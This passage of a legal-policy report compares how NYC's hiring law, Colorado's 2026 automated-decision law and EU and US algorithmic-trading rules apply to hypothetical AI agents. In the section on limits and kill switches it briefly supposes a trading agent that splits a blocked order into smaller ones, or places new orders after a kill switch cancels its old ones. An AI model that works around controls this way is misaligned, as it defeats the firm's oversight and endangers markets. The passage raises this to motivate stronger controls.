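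Of the 386 impact ratios in the audits that employers published, only nine were below 0.8, the level at which American regulators traditionally begin to suspect discrimination. These ratios may not be typical, because auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market fell below 0.8 and that some clients had paid for audits and then not published them. Publishing a low ratio could give evidence to someone suing for discrimination, and Wright and colleagues think employers may fear that more than the city's fines, which they put at a theoretical maximum of $547,500 a year. The risk of a lawsuit therefore gives employers a financial reason, besides the cost of the audit, to read the definition narrowly.

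### The Comptroller's audit of enforcement

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of how the city enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. His office called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

In the most widely repeated finding, the Comptroller's staff identified 17 potential violations among 32 companies whose compliance the city had reviewed, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, a summary from a consultancy that advises employers. The city had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026).

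The contrast is embarrassing for the city, but it has little to do with the definition. The potential violations concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and the public posting of results. All 32 companies came from lists of employers that had already published bias audits, so the comparison cannot show how many employers wrongly decided they were exempt.

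The Comptroller's staff also tested the complaints system by calling 311, the city's general information line. Most calls never reached the department, and an operator told one caller to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law. The department had received very few complaints and had not looked into why.

### How much the definition explains

Poor enforcement explains the lost complaints and the faults that the city missed in published audits. Better-trained staff could correct both without a change in the law. But the law's definition itself exempts employers whose recruiters consider a score but actually give more weight to something else, and inspections would not change that. The law firm Fisher Phillips, in *New York Lawmakers Aim to Close Loopholes*, says that employers can properly treat themselves as exempt if human managers play the predominant role.

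Some employers fall between these groups because they say they give a score little weight but follow it in practice. The definition and the enforcement are both at fault, since coverage depends on what happens inside a company, which applicants cannot see, while the city relies mainly on applicants to complain. According to the Comptroller's announcement, reposted by the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the department had particular trouble identifying violations when employers did not disclose their use of AI.

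Wright and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the law gave the department no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller's staff concluded that the law does allow proactive enforcement and that the department rarely used it. If the Comptroller's staff are right, the department could ask employers for the records it has advised them to keep and compare the scores with the outcomes.

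It seems unlikely to do so on a large scale. Timko and Schmidt report that the department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer complaint procedures and stronger reviews of bias audits. But it declined to create a process for finding violations other than through complaints, citing limited resources and saying it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. That lack of evidence is weak reassurance, because the law lets employers who consider themselves exempt stay silent.

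The promised changes could even make the problem worse. If the department examines published audits more closely but does not look for missing ones, the employers most likely to be penalized are those that admitted the law applied to them. A cautious lawyer might then advise a company with a borderline tool to reduce the official weight of the score and remove the audit from its website.

Wright and colleagues would remove most of the employer's discretion by basing coverage on the system's purpose. Their proposed definition includes any system that produces a simplified score or ranking from job seekers' data, regardless of how the employer says it uses the result. This is closer to the EU AI Act's test of intended purpose, and it would end arguments about whether a score carries 49 or 51 percent of the weight. It would still be unclear whether the law covers the hiring agent, which may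 produce neither a score nor a ranking.

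## Material influence: Colorado's 2026 law

From 1 January 2027, Colorado's new law, SB 26-189, applies to software that "materially influences" an important decision about a person, meaning that its output is more than a trivial factor and affects the result. This is a lower threshold than in New York City's hiring rules, under which a score usually has to outweigh every other criterion before an employer has any duties. Colorado's law covers jobs, lending, housing, insurance, health care, education and public benefits.

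### A law repealed before it took effect

Colorado passed its earlier law, SB 24-205, in 2024 to prevent discrimination by "high-risk artificial intelligence systems". Byte Back (2026), a legal blog, describes it as the first comprehensive state AI law in the United States. It would have imposed a duty of reasonable care on developers and deployers. According to DCI Consulting's *Colorado Moves to Overhaul its AI Act*, critics thought it too complex and burdensome. Legislators failed to amend it in 2025, then postponed its effective date from 1 February to 30 June 2026 while a working group convened by the governor, Jared Polis, drafted a replacement.

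The Colorado General Assembly's official record, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), shows that senators introduced the replacement bill, SB 26-189, on 1 May 2026 and Polis signed it on 14 May, less than seven weeks before the old law was due to start. Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act* (2026) explains that the new law omits the duty of reasonable care and the mandatory risk-management programmes and impact assessments. Most of what remains helps people who have already received an unfavourable decision.

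The new law also changed the test for which AI is covered. The 2024 law covered AI that was a "substantial factor" in a decision, which required only that the AI assist the decision and be capable of altering it, according to Mondaq's *The Colorado AI Policy Work Group Proposes an Updated Framework*. Under the new law, the output must actually affect the outcome. A lawyer could have applied the old test to a system before anyone used it, but the result of the new test may differ between two applicants scored by the same software.

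### From "AI" to "ADMT"

Colorado's 2026 law defines automated decision-making technology (ADMT) as technology that processes personal data and uses computation to generate output used to "make, guide, or assist" a decision, judgment or determination about an individual.

This definition avoids the arguments about technique that arise in the EU and New York. A credit scorecard qualifies because it computes a score from an applicant's data, whether or not logistic regression counts as inference. A résumé filter also qualifies, even if a recruiter chose all the keywords and points. The Colorado Department of Law's draft rules for the new law, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules*, describe a system that refuses someone a grant towards buying a home because the applicant's income is above $75,000. The department treats this as covered ADMT,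 although the software only compares two numbers.

The definition excludes spreadsheets only if they require human analysis and do not use machine learning or large language models. The formula that cut benefits in Idaho would not qualify for this exclusion if it set the amounts without anyone analysing them. But the statute also excludes "calculators" without defining when a spreadsheet formula counts as one.

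Colorado's law covers a broad range of techniques, but it applies only when a system handles personal data and there is a decision about an individual. The purchasing agent normally compares companies, and the trading agent makes decisions about shares. The operations agent might handle personal data when it deletes a hospital's files. The loss could delay treatment for hundreds of patients, but the agent would not have made a decision about any of them. The statute also excludes activities relating to cybersecurity and system reliability.

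Dropping "AI" made little practical difference in Colorado, because the 2024 law, like the 2026 one, was aimed at decisions about people. The change may matter more later, since legislators would have to rewrite the law's basic term to cover another kind of agent. The EU's basic term already covers nearly all agents, so the EU can bring another kind into its high-risk category by adding a use to a list.

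### When an action counts as a decision

Colorado defines a consequential decision as a "decision, determination, or action" about a consumer that relates to one of the seven covered fields. The word "action" makes the definition easier to apply to agents. When the hiring agent sends interview invitations to eight people, it takes an action relating to their selection for a job, so no one has to identify a score before applying the definition.

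The rest of the test fits agents less well. The definition of "materially influence" requires an output to be a factor "used in making" the decision, which suggests that software produces something and a person then uses it. If the agent sends the invitations itself, the output and the decision are the same event. An employer could therefore argue that it used no output to make a decision, but this argument is weak because ADMT includes technology whose output is used to "make" a decision, and several examples in the draft rules involve a system that is the "sole basis" for a decision.

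Colorado also protects more people than New York City does. Its definition of "consumer" includes job applicants who live in the state and anyone a business evaluates for access to an opportunity in Colorado. In the warehouse example, the 180 people the hiring agent discarded before contacting anyone would have at least an arguable case.

The employer's best reply is that the statute excludes "search" from consequential decisions. The word appears in a list with advertising, marketing, product recommendations and content moderation, so it probably refers to search engines and similar services. But the statute doesn't define it, and finding candidates is a search in the ordinary sense. A regulator might also hesitate to apply the law here, because the employer would then have to send 180 people who had never heard of the job an explanation of why they didn't get it.

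### Exclusions that an agent might use

**Summaries and drafts.** A tool is not ADMT if an individual uses it "solely" to summarise, organise, translate, draft, route or present information for human review of administrative processing. A separate exclusion removes summaries from consequential decisions, but only if the system produces no score, ranking, recommendation or "other inference" that materially influences the outcome. The August draft rules define "other inference" as any opinion, characterisation or non-objective conclusion.

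That definition would settle a case that New York's rules leave uncertain. The hiring agent is summarising if it reports that a candidate has worked in warehouses for six years, but it has reached an opinion if it calls her "a weak communicator". The employer could still rely on the other exclusion, which has no condition about inferences, but would have to argue that a tool that gives opinions is used "solely" to summarise. An agent that also chooses whom to interview is plainly not used solely for that purpose.

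**Scheduling and triage.** The statute excludes routine scheduling, administrative routing, customer service triage and workflow management, provided that they do not materially influence access to a covered opportunity. Booking an interview for a candidate someone has already chosen meets this condition. If the agent instead offered every candidate three time slots on the same day and dropped those who could not attend, it would not meet the condition, because it would be deciding who gets an interview.

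Technology that communicates with consumers in natural language, for example to answer questions or generate content, is not ADMT if it meets two conditions. It must not be contracted, advertised, marketed, configured or intended for use in a consequential decision, and an acceptable use policy must prohibit using its content for one. General-purpose chatbots are therefore not automatically exempt. A chatbot whose provider never mentions hiring does not qualify without such a policy, and neither does one whose terms prohibit use in hiring but whose website advertises that use.

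The exclusion matters only when someone ignores the policy, and its wording is least clear in that situation. An employee might paste twenty applications into a chatbot and ask for the best five. Read literally, "a person" includes her, and she intends to use the chatbot in a consequential decision, so the employer can't rely on the exclusion. If "a person" means only the companies that supply or deploy the chatbot, the exclusion applies and the fifteen rejected applicants have no rights under the law. The literal reading seems better because it protects the people affected, and separate provisions of the statute protect a developer whose customer departs from the intended use.

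An agent may also fail to qualify for the exclusion because the permitted purposes all involve communication. An agent that moves an application to a "rejected" folder has done more than communicate.

CCIA (2026), a technology industry association, asked for much more: a presumption that general-purpose AI tools do not trigger the law if a human retains full authority over the decision, even when the human refers to the output. That would bring Colorado's test close to California's, but without requiring the human to do any analysis.

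### One rejection under two draft standards

The statute lets the Attorney General write rules on the meaning of "materially influence". On 11 August 2026 his office published two alternatives in the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) and asked which it should adopt. An example illustrates the difference. The scoring tool gives an applicant for the warehouse job 41 points out of 100. The recruiter sees the score, spends five minutes on the application, notices that the applicant has never managed staff, and rejects him.

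Both alternatives presume that an output, such as a score, materially influenced a decision if it pertains to the individual, matches the outcome, and either reached the decision-maker or screened the information that did. The score of 41 meets these conditions, so the employer needs evidence to rebut the presumption. The alternatives differ in what evidence is enough.

| | Standard 1 (stricter) | Standard 2 (looser) |
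|---|---|---|
| Which factors are too small to count | Those with only a "trifling, trivial, or incidental" impact | Those that are not a "substantial factor" |
| Other factors mattered more | Not enough by itself to exempt the score | May exempt the score if they played a significantly larger role |
| Evidence that helps the employer | The recruiter recorded her view before seeing the score, never saw it, or decided against it; she applied another documented cut-off; or other evidence shows independent judgment | She independently reviewed substantial other information that supports the result, and had the authority and knowledge to decide |
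| Likely result for this applicant | The law applies | The law does not apply if the employer can document the review |

The order of events matters under the stricter standard. The employer could avoid the duties by hiding the score until the recruiter had written down her own view, which would also protect her from automation bias. Under the looser standard, she could look at the score first and then find reasons in the application to support it, and her notes would read the same as if she had judged independently.

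The stricter standard is also closer to the statute. Lawyers usually use "de minimis" for something too small to matter, and a factor can be well above that without being substantial. Few people would call a score trivial if it counted for 20 percent of a decision, but under the looser standard an employer could claim that the other 80 percent played a significantly larger role. Comparing weights this way brings back some of New York's difficulties, including the temptation to adjust the official percentages.

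Colorado's presumption works best for candidates the recruiter never sees. In the warehouse example, the hiring agent dropped 37 candidates before showing the recruiter a list. Its selection "screened" the information available to her and matched the outcome for all 37. Under the looser standard, the employer cannot rebut the presumption, because nobody reviewed those candidates independently. The stricter standard leaves a gap, because an employer can rebut the presumption by showing that the decision-maker did not view the output, and the recruiter never saw the agent's reasons for rejecting the 37. The department presumably meant an output that played no part in the decision, but its draft did not make that clear.

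The securities industry group SIFMA (2026) asked for the looser standard with further changes, and for confirmation that automated "out-sorting" for human review is not material influence. The confirmation is reasonable for cases the software passes to a person for a full decision, but it would create a large loophole if it also covered the cases the software does not pass on.

### The October draft and the hearing

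The Attorney General's office circulated an interim draft on 6 October. Crenshaw (2026) reports in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that the draft adopts the looser standard but keeps the presumption. The draft also accepts consistently applied hard cut-offs as grounds for rebuttal. Crenshaw wrote for the US Chamber of Commerce, which welcomed the choice of standard and objected to most of the rest.

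The Chamber mainly objects that the presumption confuses correlation with causation. A trained reviewer may agree with the software because both are right, and the more accurate the software is, the more often the presumption will apply. The Chamber asked the department to drop the condition that the output match the outcome and to look instead at the reviewer's authority, knowledge and independent work.

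Crenshaw is right that agreement does not prove influence. But a presumption only determines who has to produce evidence, and the employer has the notes, the screen records and the recruiter, while the rejected applicant has none of these. The drawback is that an employer with a good tool and careful staff also has to document its reviews in a large share of cases, which will burden a small firm.

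The Chamber also wanted confirmation that software applying fixed "if-then" criteria is not covered ADMT, because it exercises no discretion. Coverage would then depend again on the technique the software uses. The system that refuses a homebuyer's grant to anyone with an income above $75,000 would be exempt, even if it had the wrong income on file. Accepting cut-offs as a ground for rebuttal concedes less, but it could have much the same effect if an employer may rely on a cut-off that the software itself applied.

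EPIC's lawyer, Kara Williams, made the opposite criticism at the public hearing on 26 October, testifying that many of the draft rules would let deployers "continue to avoid responsibility". In July, EPIC had asked the department to close loopholes in the statute itself. The looser standard gives some support to EPIC's concern, because an employer can now escape the law based on its own account of what a recruiter did.

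Business groups from technology, banking and other industries complained at the hearing about conflicts with existing laws and the short time left to comply, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. The Chamber had asked for at least twelve months after publication of the final rules.

The Attorney General does not appear to have published final rules as of early December. The statute requires him to adopt rules on explanations and consumer rights by 1 January 2027, but leaves rules on material influence to his discretion. Davis Polk says the law takes effect only if he finishes in time. The statute contains no such condition, so a company that waits for the rules could be bound by the statute alone.

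### Enforcement and the xAI lawsuit

Elon Musk's AI company xAI sued in April 2026 over the 2024 law. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reported that enforcement was "currently suspended" as a result and that the litigation was continuing. The lawsuit's exact effect on the new law is unclear. Legislators repealed the law xAI had challenged, and nobody could enforce the replacement in October because it had not yet taken effect.

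The Attorney General appears to be planning lenient enforcement from January. Crenshaw quotes a letter accompanying the October draft in which his office promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt. The Chamber objected that the promise is not binding and does not define those terms.

Only the Attorney General can enforce the law's disclosure duties and consumer rights. Until 2030, the office must usually give a company 60 days to correct a violation before suing, unless the company acted knowingly or repeatedly. Legislators gave the Attorney General's department $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would take less than half of one employee's time. The state is therefore unlikely to quickly correct an employer that wrongly decides its scores do not influence anyone's decisions. This was also the main weakness of New York's law.

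### What a deployer has to do

A deployer's duties begin before the decision, when it must tell people that it uses covered ADMT. A prominent public notice is enough. An employer cannot know in advance whether a score will affect the outcome for a particular applicant, so the safe course is to notify everyone.

If the decision goes against someone, the deployer has 30 days to describe in plain language what it decided and what part the software played. It must also explain how to get further details, such as the software's name, version and developer and the sources of the data. Under the August draft, the deployer would also have to give the main reasons. It would have to tell a person with a risk score of 82 out of 100 what the score was, and an employer could not just cite "internal standards".

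That draft set a much heavier requirement for agents, under which a deployer does not comply if it cannot accurately explain the principal reasons for the software's influence. A language model can always write a reason on request, but that reason may not be what produced the result. Read strictly, the requirement would stop an employer from using the hiring agent to reject people unless the employer could establish the real reasons some other way, perhaps by making the agent apply written criteria and record the evidence for each.

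The person can then ask for instructions on how to correct inaccurate personal data. This right does not cover opinions, predictions or scores. For example, an applicant can correct a wrong employment date but not the 41 points that the tool derived from it. However, the August draft would require the employer to repeat the decision with the correct date.

Some deployers have lighter duties. Insurers covered by the state's separate rules on algorithms count as compliant in their insurance business, and health care organisations covered by federal privacy law are exempt from most of the law, except when they act as employers. Small businesses have no general exemption. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) contrasts this with California, whose rules apply only to businesses that meet a threshold, such as about $28 million in yearly revenue.

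### Human review after the decision

After an adverse outcome, a person can also ask for "meaningful human review", which the deployer must offer "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have training for the task, authority to change the decision, and enough information to understand the limitations of the system's output and the principal factors behind it. The reviewer must also consider relevant primary evidence and not default to the system's output.

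These requirements resemble California's conditions for human involvement but have a different legal effect. California's rules don't cover the software if a competent person conducts a review before the decision, while Colorado requires deployers already covered by its law to provide a review afterwards. The looser standard makes this difference less clear, because a good review before the decision can also rebut the presumption.

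The August draft added that, where feasible, the reviewer should not be the original decision-maker or that person's subordinate. It also said that ADMT may not assist in the review. For one of the 37 rejected warehouse candidates, someone would have to read the full answers without the agent's help. Reviewing all 37 would take only a few hours, so the employer could hardly call it commercially unreasonable. But the draft gave a deployer 45 days to answer and required it to suspend the adverse outcome only "where possible", so the job might be gone before the candidate got an answer.

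In one of the draft's examples, a shop refuses a customer a store credit card. The reviewer checks that the software worked properly and that the customer's credit score was too low, but doesn't examine the underlying evidence. This review could miss cases where a system works as designed but rejects someone it should have accepted. It is also hard to reconcile with the statute's requirement to consider relevant primary evidence.

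The Chamber objected to the October version of these rules as too prescriptive. Crenshaw argues that the statute requires only a trained person with authority to override the decision, but he omits its provisions on primary evidence and its ban on defaulting to the output. His criticism is fairer for duties the department added itself, such as the 15-day deadline for listing third parties that hold relevant data about the person.

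### Companies that build on another company's model

Most agents involve at least three companies. One trains the language model, another builds the agent, and a third uses it. Colorado requires a developer of covered ADMT to give deployers documentation on intended uses, training data, known limitations and human review. The August draft extends this duty to a "midstream developer", which builds a product on another developer's covered ADMT. The midstream developer must make reasonable efforts to get the original developer's documentation and pass it on.

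The department's example is a company that sells an application built on other companies' large language models. Under the statute, however, the maker of a component is a developer only if it designed, marketed or otherwise intended the component for use in covered ADMT, and it has no duties if someone integrates the component without the maker's actual knowledge. These limits will often exempt the maker of a general-purpose AI model, especially if its use policy forbids consequential decisions. The seller of the hiring agent may therefore ask for documents that the model's maker was not required to write.

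A customer can also give a product a new use, as the small hotel did when it told its office agent to pick job applicants. The EU's AI Act might make the hotel a provider. Colorado exempts a business that develops and uses ADMT for internal purposes, so the hotel would normally be only a deployer. That is more sensible, since the hotel only gave the agent an instruction. But the seller doesn't have to give the hotel documentation for a use the seller never intended, and the hotel still has to explain each rejection.

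Developers must also report material updates, including changes to model parameters or default settings that are likely to affect the results. This requirement covers a new model inside the hiring agent. It probably does not cover an agent that gradually changes its choices because of notes it has stored, since nobody has released a new version.

The department has not settled who is responsible when a vendor runs the software. In its August notice, it asked which company should have the deployer's duties if a staffing agency operates the ADMT and an employer relies on the output. The statute is written as if the business making the decision also operates the technology, which is often not the case when an agent is sold as a service. Unless the department resolves this in the final rules, a rejected applicant could receive an explanation from both companies or from neither.

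## Control of an order: financial rules on algorithmic trading

Colorado's law applies to decisions about people, so it does not cover the trading agent, which reads the news and buys and sells shares. EU financial law does cover it, because its test concerns the order that reaches the market. Under MiFID II, the directive that governs most securities trading in the EU, trading is algorithmic if a computer determines at least one parameter of an order, such as its price or size. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's financial markets regulator, says this holds even if a trader approves the order.

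ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) is the fullest guide to the definition. ESMA published it on 26 February for the national authorities that supervise trading firms, and described it in the announcement as a non-binding tool for making their practices more consistent (ESMA, 2026). A firm can therefore dispute ESMA's reading, though its own supervisor will probably follow it.

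### One parameter is enough

Article 4(1)(39) of MiFID II defines algorithmic trading as trading in which a computer algorithm automatically determines order parameters "with limited or no human intervention" (quoted in a Hogan Lovells client note, 2016). These parameters include whether to initiate an order, its timing, price and quantity, and how to manage it after submission. The definition excludes systems used only to route orders, process them without determining any parameter, confirm them or handle trades already made.

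Whether a program counts as a trading algorithm does not depend on the technique it uses. ESMA describes an algorithm as a computerised set of instructions or rules that autonomously determines at least one parameter of an order. A three-line script that sells a share when its price falls below €40 would count as an algorithm, although its fixed rules would keep it outside the AI Act's definition of an AI system.

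The words about human intervention are harder to interpret. Many firms require a trader to authorise orders before they go out, and ESMA expects some of them to argue that their trading is therefore not algorithmic. ESMA rejects this argument because a computer has still determined parameters of the order. On this view, human intervention takes trading outside the definition only if a person determines every parameter.

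A supplementary EU regulation supports ESMA's reading of "limited or no human intervention", though a firm could object that this reading leaves the phrase with very little effect. Article 18 of the regulation, in the UK version reproduced in Better Regulation's *Article 18 Algorithmic trading*, treats human intervention as limited if an automated system makes decisions at any stage of initiating, generating, routing or executing orders "according to pre-determined parameters". If software made such a decision earlier, human intervention is still limited even when a person approves the order at the last stage.

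The resulting category is very large. ESMA observes that professional trading without algorithms is now the exception. MiFID II thus defines algorithmic trading very broadly and distinguishes between firms mainly through their duties, which vary with the size and complexity of their trading.

### Routers and alerts

The definition of algorithmic trading excludes simple routers, which only send a finished order to an exchange, but covers smart order routers, which determine more than the order's destination. If a trader wants to buy 10,000 shares, for example, a smart router might buy 4,000 at once, hold back the rest to avoid pushing up the price, and change the price it offers for them as the market moves.

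The boundary is less clear for a router that only chooses between exchanges but uses a sophisticated method to do so. The directive seems to exclude such a router, because it exempts systems used only for routing to "one or more trading venues". ESMA, however, treats software as algorithmic trading if it moves the unfilled part of an order from one exchange to another in response to live prices, or if it picks a venue by cost or speed in a way that goes "beyond simple routing". ESMA does not explain how much calculation a simple router may do.

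Software that only alerts a trader to an opportunity is also outside the definition, provided the trade is not executed algorithmically, according to a question-and-answer document from ESMA (2017). In practice, a trader who sees an alert will often hand the purchase to an execution algorithm that spreads it over the day, which makes the trading algorithmic regardless of what prompted it.

### Three versions of the trading agent

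Suppose a drug company announces that an important trial has failed, and the trading agent infers from the announcement that a competitor's shares are likely to rise. The agent's owner could have set it up in any of three ways.

| What the agent does | What the trader does | Is it algorithmic trading? |
|---|---|---|
| Suggests buying the competitor's shares | Decides whether to buy, when, how many and at what price, then enters the order by hand | No |
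| Fills in an order for 5,000 shares at no more than €31.20 | Reads the order and approves it | Yes, because software determined the quantity and price |
| Sends the order itself and later changes or cancels it | Nothing | Yes |

An order is algorithmic if a system fills in its details, but not if the system only suggests which share to trade. If the trader lowers the agent's price to €31 but leaves the quantity unchanged, the order is still algorithmic. This line is earlier than many people would expect. Laws that exempt systems with human sign-off draw it roughly at the point where a person is no longer involved.

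A firm might try to stay exempt by having the agent write "about 5,000 shares below €31.20 looks sensible" in a message to the trader, who then types the figures into an order form. The agent has done the same work as before. A supervisor could reasonably say that the agent has done more than inform her of an opportunity, while the firm would say that she made up her own mind. ESMA does not discuss this case.

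Whether the trader types the order herself may also affect which duties apply. A September 2015 draft of the detailed rules, *RTS 6* (2015), proposed to exempt some algorithms from testing if they only make investment decisions and people execute the resulting orders by non-automated means. An agent might fit that description if the trader re-enters its figures by hand, but it would not if its orders go out electronically when she presses "approve".

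A firm whose agent only suggests trades still needs controls. Under their general risk management duties, ESMA expects even firms that trade entirely by hand to guard against mistaken orders, for instance with limits on order size.

An agent's owner might also argue that the agent did not follow the "pre-determined parameters" mentioned in Article 18, because nobody wrote a rule connecting failed drug trials with competitors' shares. This argument is of little use when the agent trades alone, because there is no human intervention to assess and the directive's own words are enough. It is stronger when a trader approves each order, because ESMA's position then depends partly on Article 18. But the owner has normally determined the agent's instructions, budget and permitted markets in advance. It would also be perverse if software escaped the rules because its owner was less able to predict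 what it would do.

### Limits, monitoring and the power to stop

Most of the duties that follow are in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016), which the industry calls RTS 6. They concern the safety of the market. The agent's owner must be able to stop the agent, but the drug company's competitor has no right to an explanation of why the agent bought its shares.

A firm must test an algorithm before using it and again after any material change. ESMA defines a material change as one that may alter the algorithm's behaviour, risk profile or compliance. Examples include trading a new type of asset, using a different data feed and retraining a machine learning component. ESMA also warns that small adjustments can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. Firms must check that their systems could handle twice the highest volume of trading in the previous six months.

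Every order must then pass pre-trade controls. A price collar rejects orders too far from the market price. Other limits apply to order value, order volume, the number of messages a firm sends and repeated executions of the same strategy. These limits must work as "hard blocks", which traders cannot override on their own authority. ESMA also strongly recommends "soft blocks", which warn traders that an order is approaching a limit and let them dismiss the warning.

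The May 2022 flash crash in Nordic share markets, which led to ESMA's work on these controls, illustrates the difference. A trader at Citigroup in London meant to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million but mistakenly created one worth $444 billion. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, which fined the firm in 2024, found that the trader could dismiss the pop-up warning without reading all the alerts in it. Citigroup's controls blocked part of the basket, but an execution algorithm sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the order. The trader was involved throughout, but a hard block on the whole basket would have been a better safeguard than the trader's approval.

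Hard blocks suit agents well because they work without anyone understanding why the agent placed an order, but they need careful design. Suppose the limit is €1 million per order and the agent is trying to buy €3 million of shares. After a rejection, it might place three orders of €1 million. ESMA says that traders must not be able to get around a block by slicing an order, and it expects firms to apply limits to the original "parent" order as well as to the "child" orders cut from it. But the agent may never have created a parent order. It may have placed each of the three orders as the next sensible step towards its goal. To catch this, the firm needs a limit on the agent's total purchases over a period, enforced by software that the agent cannot change.

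ESMA suggests coding hard limits into the algorithm where possible. That is good advice for conventional software but doubtful for a language model, which may not reliably follow a limit written into its instructions. Nannini and colleagues advise keeping controls outside the model, which seems safer here.

While an algorithm is trading, both the trader in charge and an independent risk function must monitor it in real time. The head of the trading desk does not count as independent, and ESMA says an IT department lacks the powers to challenge a trader. The firm must also have a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel all its unexecuted orders. If the algorithm is an AI agent, the firm should cut off its market access at the same time, or the agent may respond to the cancellations by placing new orders.

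Each year, the firm must assess its compliance with RTS 6 article by article. Its risk function carries out the assessment and senior management approves it. The rules do not mention AI, but ESMA tells national authorities to check how firms have taken AI into account in the assessment. ESMA also infers from a rule on the knowledge of compliance staff that trading algorithms should be explainable, and that a firm must be able to explain how AI affects an algorithm's decisions. This could be a demanding standard for an agent built on a language model, though ESMA does not say how detailed the explanation has to be.

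### Bought-in agents and chains of firms

A trading firm that buys an algorithm remains fully and solely responsible for complying with the rules. Its contract should let it inspect test records and suspend the algorithm without the supplier's consent. Most firms with a trading agent would rent a language model from a developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic. They can easily disconnect the model, but they may have trouble getting records of how the developer tested it. If the developer replaces the model with a newer one, the firm should assume it must retest the agent, even if the firm itself changed nothing. It could reduce this problem by paying for access to a fixed version.

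Responsibility is harder to allocate when one firm's algorithm generates an order and another firm executes it. ESMA (2016) advised that a firm does not trade algorithmically if it merely passes a client's order to a firm that does. In the opposite case, the 2026 briefing treats the executing firm as engaged in algorithmic trading because of the algorithm that started the order. The law firm CMS doubts that this is workable and says in *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* that it is unclear whether ESMA meant the passage only for outsourced trading.

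The doubt is justified, because a broker may receive an ordinary-looking order for 5,000 shares from a small investment company without knowing that an agent chose the number. If ESMA's passage applies, the broker is responsible for an algorithm it cannot see or test. The broker's responsibility is clearer when it gives a client direct electronic access to an exchange under the broker's name. ESMA says that such a broker must apply its own pre-trade controls to everything the client sends, and that it alone is responsible for the client's compliance if the client is not a regulated investment firm.

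The rules cover only financial instruments, so they normally do not apply when the purchasing agent orders steel or office chairs. CMS notes that wholesale energy products may come under separate rules on algorithmic trading. A purchasing agent that buys a factory's electricity on a wholesale market might therefore be subject to duties that do not apply to its other purchases.

### Testing a strategy that the agent has just devised

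RTS 6 requires firms to test each algorithmic trading strategy as well as each algorithm. Until the 2026 briefing, there was no official way to tell one strategy from another. ESMA now defines a strategy as a set of decision logic that autonomously pursues a defined trading objective, such as profiting from price differences between markets. A strategy must produce observable trading behaviour and be distinguishable from others, so that supervisors can trace disorderly trading to its cause. ESMA warns that, without a shared definition, a firm may treat all its algorithmic trading as one strategy or claim to have thousands.

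Both mistakes are easy to make with an agent that devises its own strategies. Its owner may have given it only one instruction, to make money from the news within a budget. On Monday it might respond to bad news about a drug company by buying shares in a competitor. On Tuesday it might notice that two banks' shares usually move together and bet that a gap between them will close. By Wednesday it might be offering to buy and sell a thinly traded share at the same time to earn the difference between the two prices.

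The owner could treat the agent as a single strategy with a single objective. The paperwork would be simple, but a successful test on Monday would be almost no evidence of how the agent would trade on Wednesday. The owner could instead treat each new plan as a new strategy that needs testing before use. This fits ESMA's definition better, since each plan has its own decision logic and visible behaviour. But it would remove most of the agent's value, because the opportunity would usually be gone by the time the tests were complete.

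Whether a new plan is a "material change" is also uncertain. ESMA's definition refers to a modification, and most of its examples are changes that people make to software. When the agent changes its plan, the code, model and instructions stay the same. But one example is an alteration in how the algorithm determines price, timing or quantity, which describes the agent's change from Monday to Tuesday. Retesting is meant to catch new behaviour before it reaches the market, so the better view is that a substantially new plan needs a test, whether a person or the agent devised it.

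The tests need some adjustment for language models. A conventional algorithm normally gives the same answer to the same data, so one run of each scenario may be enough. A language model may give different answers, so the firm has to run each scenario many times and look at the worst results as well as the average. Replaying old news is also unreliable, because the model may have learned from its training data what happened next. For example, an agent might predict the bank failures of 2023 only because its model was trained on reports of them.

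A more workable approach is for the firm to test a dozen strategies in the usual way, then let the agent choose among them and set their parameters within tested ranges. The firm would still have to test how the agent chooses, because ESMA treats the automated choice of an execution strategy as part of algorithmic trading. But it could do so in advance, and the log would record which strategy was responsible for any trade. The drawback is that the agent would be less inventive than its supplier probably advertised.

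ESMA describes firms that use generative AI and other advanced techniques to produce trading signals. Conventional algorithms then act on those signals, often with no human in between. ESMA expects these firms to consider the risks of such signals when they set pre-trade limits, including whether the technology behind a signal is deterministic. A firm must include the language model in this assessment even if the model only supplies information, because the order that follows is algorithmic.

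The AI Act does not fill the gaps in testing. ESMA confirms that the Act does not currently classify AI-based algorithmic trading as high-risk, and that the list of high-risk uses is subject to annual review. The detailed EU duties for a trading agent therefore come from financial rules that predate language-model agents.

### The American rule that never took effect

In 2015, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees US futures markets, proposed a test close to ESMA's in Regulation AT. The rule would have covered an order unless a person had manually entered every parameter and no software had any further discretion over it before submission. It would also have covered the agent that fills in an order for approval, if the order was for futures.

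The CFTC's proposed Regulation AT would have required pre-trade controls and testing, and some trading firms would have had to register with the agency for the first time. The most contentious part would have given the agency access to firms' source code, which firms regard as their most valuable secret. A revised version in 2016 made access harder but did not satisfy the critics. The CFTC withdrew the proposal in June 2020.

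Its replacement, which the CFTC adopted in December 2020, consists of three short principles for exchanges. An exchange must have rules to prevent, detect and reduce disruptions caused by electronic trading, must subject all electronic orders to pre-trade risk controls, and must promptly tell the CFTC about significant disruptions. The principles apply whether or not an algorithm was involved, so the exchange does not have to find out how much a trader contributed to an order. Their weakness is that an exchange sees only the orders, and the principles do not require anyone to test an agent before it trades. An agent following a bad strategy could send a long series of orders that each look normal.

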